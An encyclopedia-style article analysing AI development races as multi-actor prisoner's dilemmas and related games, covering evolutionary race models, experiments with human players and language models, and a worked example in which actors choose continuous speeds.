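# Multi-actor prisoner's dilemmas in AI races where each actor chooses how fast to invest

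## The prisoner's dilemma and why it is applied to AI development

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by acting against the common interest, whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off if everyone held back. Company heads, researchers and journalists now apply the term to the development of artificial intelligence. Several companies and states are building increasingly capable AI systems at the same time, and each chooses its speed, meaning how much it invests in advancing capability per unit of time. A faster actor gains ground on its rivals, but it may also make a catastrophe more likely, which would harm the rivals too.

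The main companies in the AI race are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through Google DeepMind) and xAI, and the states are the United States and China. To study when these actors would slow down, economists and political scientists use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### The game with two actors

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both receive token sentences on a firearms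 charge. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both confess.

Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting". In an AI race, an actor cooperates by keeping to a slower speed and defects by going faster. The table gives one actor's payoffs; the other actor's are the same with the roles exchanged.

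| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor cooperates** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Actor defects** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

The numbers are only an illustration. What makes the game a prisoner's dilemma is their order: T > R > P > S.

An actor's best response is the choice with the highest payoff, given what the others do. Here defecting is the best response to cooperation, since 5 is more than 3, and to defection, since 1 is more than 0. Defecting is therefore strictly dominant, meaning that it gives a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the others do. An actor with a dominant choice needs to know only its own payoffs. In a single round, learning that its rival is trustworthy would not change its decision, because it gains most by exploiting a trustworthy rival.

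A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. The joint optimum, the set of choices with the highest total payoff, is mutual cooperation, which yields 6, compared with 5 when only one actor defects and 2 when both do. The joint optimum depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. If T were 8, the total would be highest when one actor defected and the other cooperated. Many definitions therefore require R to be at least the average of T and S.

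### More than two actors

The usual extension to many actors is the public goods game. Suppose five actors hold 10 units each and can either contribute them all to a common pot or keep them all. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among all five, whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes, each ends with 20. If nobody does, each keeps 10. An actor that keeps its units while the other four contribute ends with 26, and a lone contributor ends with 4. Keeping the 10 units leaves an actor with 6 more than contributing them would, however many others contribute.

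When people speak of a prisoner's dilemma among several AI developers, they have this structure in mind. Each developer gains by defecting, however many of the others cooperate, and all prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's strict definition, taken from Molander, also requires that each additional cooperator raise the total payoff. The example meets that requirement because each contribution of 10 creates 20.

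Adding actors to this game makes defection more tempting. With twenty actors and the same doubling, a contributor gets back 1 unit of its 10 instead of 4. But the encyclopedia reports an objection from Brennan and Brooks, who argue that in more realistic cases the temptation depends on how many others already cooperate, not on the size of the group. So the effect of adding actors depends on the particular payoffs and can't be inferred just from the game being called a prisoner's dilemma.

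Two variants of the dilemma matter for AI. In Garrett Hardin's tragedy of the commons, herdsmen ruin a shared pasture by adding cattle, but their total benefit is highest when they graze some cattle rather than none. Similarly, the best speed for AI developers as a group need not be zero. The philosopher Philip Pettit drew attention to the second variant, in which one defector can leave the cooperators worse off than if everyone had defected. This does not happen in the five-actor example, where the four contributors still have 16 each after one actor defects, more than the 10 they would get if nobody contributed. Pettit's example is disarmament, where a single holdout can subjugate everyone who gave up their weapons. The fear that one AI developer would race ahead and dominate those who had slowed down has the same form.

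Speed is also a matter of degree, and when actors have more than two options, defecting may no longer be dominant because the best response depends on what the others do. The game can still have only one equilibrium, which everyone likes less than some cooperative outcome. The encyclopedia calls this an "equilibrium" prisoner's dilemma, to distinguish it from the kind with a dominant choice. An actor that picks its speed from a continuous scale could be in an equilibrium prisoner's dilemma without having a dominant choice.

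### Games with a different order of payoffs

Small changes in the order of the four payoffs produce games that people often confuse with the prisoner's dilemma.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect, whatever the other does |
| Stag hunt | R above both T and P, with S lowest | Do what the other does |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Do the opposite of what the other does |
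| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Defect, and both actors prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation |

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one where everyone hunts the stag and one where everyone hunts hares, and which one the hunters reach depends on how confident they are that the others will cooperate. If a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a failed stag hunt is worth nothing, a hunter who thinks a single partner has even odds of staying expects 2 from the stag and takes the hare. If the hunt needs four partners, each with even odds of staying, the chance that all four stay is one in sixteen. Analysts disagree about which row of the table the AI race belongs in.

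### Repetition

Actors that face the same choice again and again can answer a rival's past conduct. The simplest way of doing so is grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever. Whether that threat deters anyone depends on the discount factor, a number between zero and one that expresses how much an actor values the next period's payoff against this period's. Write it as δ. If everyone plays grim trigger, an actor that keeps cooperating receives R in every period, worth R/(1 − δ) in all. An actor that defects receives T once and P ever after, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is therefore the better choice when

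δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The threshold is one half with the payoffs in the first table. In the five-actor game it is 6/16, or 0.375, if a single defection ends everyone's contributions.

John Nash described this strategy in comments on a draft of Flood's report. He also pointed out that the discount factor can represent a fixed chance that the game continues for another round. An actor that expects the race to end soon has less to fear from later punishment.

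The threat of punishment has other weaknesses. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody can punish a defection in that round, so everyone defects in it. That removes the deterrent in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People do not always follow this reasoning. The two colleagues whom Flood and Dresher persuaded to play a hundred rounds often cooperated. Actors must also notice a defection before they can punish it. Even patient actors with perfect information may fail to cooperate, because defecting in every round remains an equilibrium of the repeated game.

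### "If we slow, they will not"

AI developers make a less formal argument about themselves, that each would slow down if the others did but none will do it alone.

In Davos, Switzerland, in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing, so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," Hassabis answered (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). On another panel there, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wondered aloud why the field could not slow to the longer timeline that Hassabis expected. The moderator told him that he could just slow down. Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under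 which both sides slowed.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, introduce their economic model of two rival AI firms with these remarks, which they take to suggest that each firm would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals did the same. They also quote Amodei as saying, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." Their source is an article in the newsletter Transformer, *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, which concluded that the executives were "trapped in a prisoner's dilemma".

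The attribution is uncertain because the World Economic Forum transcript, produced by speech-recognition software, gives those two sentences to Hassabis, as a reply to the moderator's closing wish for more time. This matters little, since Amodei said in the same session that he wished the world had five to ten years. More importantly, Amodei was talking about states when he referred to the other side and doubted enforcement. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, what remained would be competition "between me and Demis", and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out. Fudenberg and Koh place the difficulty between firms, though they add in a footnote that their model may also apply to the United States and China.

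In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if there were a way to verify that its leading competitors were doing the same (quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation). OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for the means to slow progress across the whole field. They wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration (reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 2026). By the end of that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for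 safety slowdown*, 2026).

In September 2026, Connor Martin wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to see their position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither would slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Investors add to the pressure to keep going. Both companies were then preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week their chief executives called for a slower pace.

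American officials make the same argument about China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stressed the importance of staying ahead. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Qi (2026) reported that Chinese experts responded that the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to stop share the aim of containing China. A proposal that its supporters see as mutual restraint can therefore look to the other side like a way to preserve a lead.

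All of these statements come from interested parties, and most are conditional. An executive who promises to slow down once everyone else has done so gives up nothing until then. The promise also doesn't show what the executive would actually do at that point, when it would be tempting to pull ahead.

### From the argument to a model

A model that expresses the argument as payoffs needs a reward for being ahead, a risk that increases with speed, and a rule for who bears that risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard, which is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has happened yet, depends on the capability frontier, meaning the capability of the most advanced firm. A catastrophe ends both firms' profits.

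An example with invented numbers shows how these parts produce the four payoffs. Two actors compete for a prize of 100, and each can either race, meaning develop at maximum speed, or go slowly. If both choose the same speed, they split the prize evenly. If only one races, it takes 90 and the other gets 10. Slow development is safe, but if either actor races, there is some chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. A second racer adds no further risk because the frontier is already moving at full speed.

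| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | T (races alone) | R (both slow) | P (both race) | S (slows alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 | 50 | 45 | 9 |
| 50% | 45 | 50 | 25 | 5 |

At a risk of 10 percent, the payoffs are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma. At 50 percent, the game is a stag hunt, because racing alone yields a lower payoff than going slowly together. The threshold between the two is a risk of four ninths, about 44 percent, and a more unequal division of the prize would raise it.

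The last column shows the effect of who bears the risk. An actor that slows alone would get 10 if a catastrophe harmed only the racer. Because a catastrophe destroys both actors, the one that slows can expect 9 in the first row and 5 in the second. The difference is the hazard externality, the part of the risk from one actor's speed that falls on the others. The racer has no self-interested reason to take it into account.

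## Races with only two choices: safe or unsafe

In the worked example with a prize of 100, each actor chooses its speed only once. Real development takes many steps, and an actor can often see what its rivals did before it takes the next one. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of this kind, in which each actor decides at every step whether to follow safety precautions. The same four researchers and Theodor Cimpeanu later extended the model to unequal actors. In 2026, two experiments used a short version of the race, one with people and one with language models.

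### The repeated race

The race has W rounds, each representing one step of development. In every round an actor plays either SAFE or UNSAFE. A safe actor takes precautions, which lower its payoff by c, and moves at speed 1. An unsafe actor skips the precautions and moves at speed s, which is greater than 1, so it needs only W/s rounds to finish. If W is 100 and s is 1.5, an unsafe actor finishes after about 67 rounds.

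In each round, actors share a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish also wins a prize B, which is much larger than b, and actors that finish together split it. The table gives one actor's payoffs in a single round, with the values for c = 1, b = 4 and s = 1.5 in brackets.

| | The other plays SAFE | The other plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor plays SAFE** | b/2 − c (1) | b/(s + 1) − c (0.6) |
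| **Actor plays UNSAFE** | sb/(s + 1) (2.4) | b/2 (2) |

In a single round, each actor does better by playing unsafe, whatever the other does. Two unsafe actors also earn more than two safe ones, because they split the same benefit without paying for precautions. The round is therefore a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

An actor that plays UNSAFE in every round has a probability p of suffering a disaster, which wipes out everything it has earned. An actor that plays UNSAFE in half the rounds faces half that probability. In the basic version of the model, a disaster harms only the unsafe actor. Han and colleagues also include a chance that the public discovers an actor's unsafe conduct, in which case the actor loses that round's benefit.

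The comparison covers three strategies. One always plays safe, one always plays unsafe, and the third, a conditional strategy, starts safe and then copies the other actor's previous move.

To find out which strategy prevails, Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread by imitation. A population of 100 virtual actors race each other in pairs. From time to time an actor with average payoff f_A looks at another with average payoff f_B, and adopts its strategy with probability

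1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

The parameter β sets how strongly an actor's success affects whether others copy it. If β is zero, actors copy each other at random. If β is 0.1, an actor has a 73 percent chance of copying another that earns 10 more than it does. Actors also occasionally try a random strategy. The calculation gives the share of time that the population spends with each strategy in the long run.

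This method shows which behavior would spread among many actors that learn from each other's success. It is less informative about four or five companies that plan ahead and try to anticipate one another.

### When unsafe development spreads

The outcome depends on the length of the race. In a short race, the prize per round, B/W, is far larger than the benefit b. For example, a prize of 10,000 over 100 rounds is 100 per round, compared with a benefit of 4. In a long race, the benefit matters more than the prize. The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, an article for general readers about this research, calls short races "AI sprints" and long ones "AI marathons".

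For a short race, the thresholds follow from the prize alone. The model counts payoffs per round, so a prize is worth more to actors that reach it sooner. Two safe actors each receive B/2W per round. Two unsafe actors finish s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, so each can expect (1 − p)sB/2W. Both are better off safe when

p > 1 − 1/s.

That is not enough for safety to spread, because an unsafe actor that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Suppose an actor is equally likely to meet either kind. A safe actor wins half a prize against another safe actor and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe actor wins a whole prize against a safe actor and half a prize against an unsafe one, multiplied in both cases by (1 − p)s. Safe play earns more only when

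p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Between these two thresholds, everyone would be better off if all played safe, but unsafe play takes over. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and argue that regulating unsafe conduct is useful only there. If unsafe development is 50 percent faster than safe development, the zone covers disaster probabilities from 0.33 to 0.78. The order of the four payoffs changes within this zone.

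| Disaster probability (s = 1.5, short race) | Better for both actors | What spreads | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Deadlock |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | Safe | Unsafe | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe | Stag hunt |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe | Stag hunt |

Above 0.67, an actor that knew its rival was safe would do best to play safe too. Unsafe play still spreads between 0.67 and 0.78 because actors can't be sure of meeting a safe rival. Assurance about the rival's conduct would therefore help in the third row of the table but not in the second.

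The conditional strategy does not change these thresholds, because an unsafe rival gains its lead in the first round and still wins the prize if the other player copies it afterwards.

In a long race, retaliation lasts for almost the whole game and the conditional strategy does much better. With the values in the first table and no chance of discovery, it prevails over unsafe play once p exceeds 0.25, but two unsafe actors earn more than two safe ones until p reaches 0.5. Han and colleagues conclude that between these values the population is too cautious and that policy should encourage risk-taking.

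Two features of the model weaken that conclusion. First, its formulas assign the conditional actor no risk of disaster, even when it copies an unsafe rival round after round. If the conditional actor bore the same risk as the rival, its threshold would also be 0.5, and the range of excessive caution would disappear. Second, "social welfare" in the model is the developers' average payoff. Counting harm to everyone else would make safety the better collective choice at a lower disaster probability, and counting the public benefits of earlier technology would have the opposite effect.

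### More actors, shared disasters and networks

In a short race with N actors, the lower threshold stays at 1 − 1/s, but the upper one rises to 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. The dilemma zone therefore widens as the number of actors grows.

| Number of actors | Disaster probability above which safety spreads (s = 1.5) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.98 |

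A larger group is more likely to include at least one actor that plays unsafe, and a single unsafe actor is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones.

Han and colleagues also consider the case where a safe actor loses a fraction γ of its payoff when its unsafe rival suffers a disaster. This hazard externality changes almost nothing in a short race, because a safe actor that meets an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has little left to lose. In a long race, it makes restraint less rewarding, because a careful actor can still be harmed by its rival's disaster. When γ is 1, so that a disaster takes everything from both, the conditional strategy's threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

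So far every actor has been equally likely to race against every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, instead placed up to about a thousand actors in networks, where each one races against its neighbours and imitates them. The results barely changed on a square grid, where all actors have the same number of neighbours, but changed a good deal in "scale-free" networks, where most actors have few links and a few hubs have very many. In short races on scale-free networks, unsafe play became much less common, although the dilemma zone did not disappear. The hubs tended to play safe and the other actors followed them. In long races the hubs favoured unsafe play, sometimes even where safety would have been better for everyone.

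Cimpeanu and colleagues then forced some of the best-connected actors to play safe permanently. In short races, this sharply reduced unsafe play. In long races, one such actor at the largest hub was usually enough to make the whole population play safe, even when the developers would have earned more by taking risks.

These results depend on summing each actor's payoffs over all its races, so a hub earns more than others because it takes part in more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided payoffs by the number of links, the outcome was almost the same as among equal actors. They also studied inequality in connections, not in technology or money. The leading AI companies are few and all compete with one another, which is closer to the original model than to a network with a thousand members.

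### The same race with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a short race for money. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test on the rules.

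Each participant played a company in a race against one other participant. A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. The payoffs for each round were those in the first table (2.4, 2, 1 and 0.6). The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, which gives an expected length of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points. Each player could see the other's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk.

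Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all that player's points from the race. The probability of a setback was the maximum probability, p, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe. The researchers set p at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different groups. The loser kept all points earned in the rounds.

The value of p determines which game the players were in. Suppose first that each player makes the same choice in every round:

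- If both always play safe, each earns half the prize and 1 point in each of nine rounds, which makes 59.
- If both always play unsafe, each earns half the prize and 2 points per round, but may lose it all. The expected payoff is 68(1 − p).
- If only one plays unsafe, that player expects 121.6(1 − p) and the safe player gets 5.4.

| Maximum private risk p | Stable outcomes | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.132 | Both unsafe | Deadlock |
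| 0.132 to 0.515 | Both unsafe | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.515 to 0.921 | Both safe, or both unsafe | Stag hunt |
| Above 0.921 | Both safe | Safe play is best whatever the other does |

At the first threshold, 68(1 − p) falls to 59, and two unsafe players no longer earn more than two safe ones. At the second, 121.6(1 − p) falls to 59, and a player gains nothing by playing unsafe against a safe opponent. Past the third, where 68(1 − p) falls to 5.4, a player does better by staying safe even against an unsafe opponent.

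At 10 percent the race is narrowly a deadlock, with 61.2 points for two unsafe players and 59 for two safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent it is a stag hunt. None of the three groups therefore faced a prisoner's dilemma.

The players could also change their behaviour during the race, which gave them a much better way to exploit a safe opponent. In a nine-round race, a player who chooses unsafe once and safe eight times finishes half a step ahead and wins the prize. Even when p is 90 percent, that player's risk of a setback is only 10 percent, so the expected payoff is about 99 points instead of 59. When Fernández Domingos and Han added two strategies that copy the opponent, one starting safe and the other unsafe, always playing safe was not an equilibrium strategy at any of their three risk levels.

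At 90 percent, the only equilibrium among the four strategies was for both players to start safe and then copy the opponent. This strategy does well partly because losers face no risk under the rules. Against an opponent who always plays unsafe, the copying player stays half a step behind, earns an expected 16.6 points and never faces the setback. Staying behind would not protect a company from a catastrophe that destroyed the losers as well as the winner.

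From the second round on, participants played unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no such difference. Participants' attitude to risk, which the researchers measured before the race with a choice between gambles, did not predict how they played either.

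The higher rate at 10 percent is weak evidence that risk matters. The researchers added that group after seeing the first results, and the difference was only just statistically significant. Also, 69 percent of the participants in the 10 percent group were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. In regressions that took nationality and other characteristics into account, the difference in rates was no longer significant.

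The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. The odds that a participant would play unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one, depending on the regression. This suggests that people responded to unsafe play by playing unsafe themselves, as the conditional strategies do.

The claim in the paper's title has less support. When both players had just played safe, each step a participant was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. That result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left first-round choices out of the regression. After a participant's own unsafe move, the association was in the opposite direction. The analyses of opponents' moves and of race position were exploratory, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution that they do not establish causes.

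The participants also behaved less consistently than the evolutionary model predicts. When success strongly influences which strategies actors imitate, the model predicts that almost all actors will play unsafe at 10 and 60 percent and almost none will at 90 percent. It comes close to the human results only when success has very little influence on imitation and actors often choose a strategy at random.

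### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared how people and language models played the same game. It used the first five rounds played by 340 people and by seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with 60 records of play for each model.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
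| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People differed from one another far more than most models varied from race to race. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to group similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among the human players. Claude Opus 5 followed only two of them, both beginning with a safe move by each side. Three mostly safe patterns accounted for 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's records. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as the humans, but about half of its records fitted none of the patterns.

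The models also responded differently to risk. Gemini 3 Flash always played unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent, but did so only 54 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. Claude Opus 5 almost always played unsafe at the lowest risk level and almost never did at the highest. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 12 to 15 percent of the time at every level. Among people, the opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's next choice. The same was true of Claude Sonnet 5, but for two of the Gemini models the level of risk was a better predictor.

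When the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take risks instead of cautious, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's rate of unsafe play in this game therefore depends largely on the prompt and is weak evidence about any stable attitude to risk.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model showed the steady increase that one might expect from the thresholds of Han and colleagues. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of group size, because the total benefit per round stayed at 4, so the reward for safety fell as the number of companies grew. If all play safe, each company earns 0.33 per round in a group of three, nothing in a group of four and −0.2 in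 a group of five.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to one further model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. Its choices also depended on whether the letter P or Q stood for the safe option, although these labels were arbitrary. The other models were not given this test and may have understood the race better.

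### What two choices cannot express

Han (2022) reviewed his group's work on the race in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*. He noted that all of it, including the tests of penalties and voluntary commitments, dealt with the "binary extremes" of safe and unsafe development. Proposals to slow AI development usually fall between these extremes. A company might cut its speed by a fifth, or two companies that can't agree on full precautions might accept a limit halfway between their current speed and a safe one. The two-choice race has no payoffs for such cases. Actors can play safe in some rounds and unsafe in others, but they can't choose anything in between within a round.

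Two-choice models handle small differences in speed poorly. In the short race of Han and colleagues, an actor that is slightly faster than a safe rival wins the whole prize. Suppose unsafe development is only 1 percent faster but the disaster probability stays the same. Safety is then better for both actors once that probability exceeds 0.01, but it spreads only above 0.67. The dilemma zone is wider than with a speed advantage of 50 percent because the model treats speed and risk as separate numbers, so a tiny gain in speed can carry the full risk of disaster. In models with continuous speed, risk can increase gradually with speed, so an actor can weigh a little more speed against a little more risk.

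The two-choice studies also barely cover danger to others. Risk is private in the basic model and in both 2026 experiments, so an actor that plays safe never suffers from its rival's disaster. The experiment with people therefore shows how they treat a risk to their own winnings. They might have been more careful if unsafe play had endangered the other player, or less careful if safe play had no longer protected them. In the version with shared disasters, the harm reaches the other racers but nobody outside the race.

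## What changes when each actor chooses how fast to go

A simple example shows how the game changes when actors can choose any speed. Its payoff formula is invented and takes only a little algebra to solve, but it has the same main parts as the published models: a reward for progress, a contest between rivals and a shared danger.

### A worked example

Suppose that N actors each choose a speed x between 0, which means no development, and 1, which is the maximum. They choose once, at the same time. Write X for the sum of all their speeds. Each actor's payoff is

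x + (x − average speed of the others) − X²/2 − x²/2.

The first x is the value of the actor's own progress, such as better products and more revenue. The term in brackets is what the actor gains by being ahead of its rivals or loses by being behind. These gains and losses add up to zero across all the actors.

The term X²/2 is the expected harm from a catastrophe, which every actor suffers in full, whoever caused it. This harm grows with the square of total speed, from 0.08 at a total speed of 0.4 to 0.89 at 1.33. The last term, x²/2, is the actor's own cost of going fast, which includes chips, staff and rushed work.

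To find the best response, consider a small increase in speed. Per unit of speed, it adds 1 to the value of progress and 1 to the lead. It also adds X to the harm and x to the cost, the rates at which X²/2 and x²/2 grow. The actor gains by going faster as long as X + x is below 2, so its best speed is where

X + x = 2.

If the others' speeds add up to Y, the best response is therefore x = 1 − Y/2, or zero when Y is above 2. In a Nash equilibrium this condition holds for every actor at once, which is possible only if they all choose the same speed. Then X = Nx, and the equilibrium speed is

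x = 2/(N + 1).

To find the joint optimum, suppose that one speed applies to everyone. Nobody is ahead, so the contest term disappears, and each actor earns x − N²x²/2 − x²/2. A small increase in the common speed adds 1 and costs N²x + x, so the jointly best speed is

x = 1/(N² + 1).

With two actors, the equilibrium speed is 2/3 and the jointly best speed is 1/5. The equilibrium is faster because each actor treats a lead as a gain, although its rival loses the same amount, and ignores the harm its speed does to the other (the hazard externality). Without the contest term, actors choosing separately would each go at 1/3. If the contest remained but each actor bore the harm to both, each would go at 0.4.

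| Speeds of A and B | Payoff of A | Payoff of B |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 2/3 | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| Both at 1/5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A slows to 1/5, B stays at 2/3 | −0.66 | 0.54 |
| A slows to 1/5, B responds with 0.9 | −1.13 | 0.59 |

In equilibrium, both actors do worse than the zero each would get if neither developed anything. An actor can't secure zero alone, because if A withdrew completely, B would go at full speed and A would get −1.5.

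In the last row, A slows down alone and B adjusts. A cuts its speed by 0.47 and B raises its own by 0.23, which offsets about half of A's cut. A ends up much worse off because it falls far behind and still faces most of the danger.

### What a choice between two speeds hides

Now allow the same two actors only two speeds, 0 and 2/3. The table gives one actor's payoffs.

| | The other abstains | The other develops at 2/3 |
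|---|---|---|
| **Actor abstains** | 0 | −0.89 |
| **Actor develops at 2/3** | 0.89 | −0.44 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it correctly predicts that both actors develop and both regret it. But the only alternative in the table is a complete stop, so an adviser who saw only this table would recommend stopping, even though a speed of 1/5 is better for both actors.

With a continuous scale, the loss from racing is a matter of degree.

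| Speed of both actors | Payoff of each |
|---|---|
| 0.667 | −0.444 |
| 0.6 | −0.300 |
| 0.5 | −0.125 |
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0 | 0 |

A partial slowdown from 0.667 to 0.4 covers 57 percent of the distance to the best speed but brings 82 percent of the possible improvement. The first reductions help most because they prevent a lot of harm and lose little progress. Close to the best speed, the harm prevented only slightly outweighs the progress lost. Two actors at 0.4 do as well as two that stop altogether.

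The looser limit is also less tempting to break. If its rival keeps to the agreed speed, an actor can gain at most 0.49 by going faster when that speed is 0.2, and 0.16 when it is 0.4. Less patient actors could therefore keep to the looser limit.

These figures depend on harm rising smoothly with speed. Another model by Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), allows the hazard to jump when the capability frontier passes the safety threshold, the level that existing safety knowledge can handle without added risk. If the jump is large, a slowdown that still leaves the frontier above the threshold would achieve much less than the table suggests.

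The continuous game also has no dominant choice. In the two-speed table, developing is best whatever the other actor does, but on the full scale, an actor's best speed ranges from 1 if its rival stands still to 0.5 if its rival goes at full speed. This makes the game what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an "equilibrium" prisoner's dilemma.

Two actors that know each other's payoffs can still work out how fast each will go. Neither will go slower than 0.5, so neither has a reason to go faster than 0.75. But against a rival that never exceeds 0.75, going slower than 0.625 is a mistake. Each further step narrows the range around 2/3. With three actors, an actor can't rule out any speed this way, because the best response to two rivals at full speed is a speed of zero.

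An actor goes faster in this game if it is assured that its rival will hold back, whereas in a two-choice prisoner's dilemma that assurance would not change its choice. It chooses a speed of 2/3 if it expects its rival to go at 2/3, but 0.9 if it knows its rival has slowed to 0.2. Company heads who say they would slow down if their rivals did would be wrong about their own incentives in this game, unless a binding limit or the threat of retaliation held them to it.

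### More than two actors

As the number of actors grows, each one slows down, but their total speed rises.

| Number of actors | Equilibrium speed | Total | Payoff of each | Jointly best speed | Total | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | −0.44 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | −0.75 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | −1.11 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

Each actor slows because its rivals' combined speed has already made any further speed more dangerous. But it does not slow enough to offset the speed the newcomers add, so the total rises toward 2. An observer watching only one company would therefore see it slow down while the danger grew. The total that would be best for all the actors together falls, because a catastrophe now harms more of them.

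Restraint by one actor also achieves less in a larger group. If one actor cuts its speed and the others adjust, their combined response cancels half of the cut with two actors, two thirds with three and four fifths with five.

Both results rest on the assumption that every actor's speed adds to the danger. But in Fudenberg and Koh's two models, the hazard depends only on the most advanced firm, so a firm that stays behind the leader adds no risk of its own.

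### Substitutes and complements

In the worked example, an actor speeds up when its rival slows down. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes, meaning that when one actor does more, the others want to do less. If the others want to do more instead, the choices are strategic complements, and one actor's restraint encourages restraint in the rest.

The terms come from *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a study by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985) of firms that compete in more than one market. They found that a firm's aggressive move in one market can help or hurt it by changing how its rivals act in another, depending partly on whether the firms' products are substitutes or complements in this sense.

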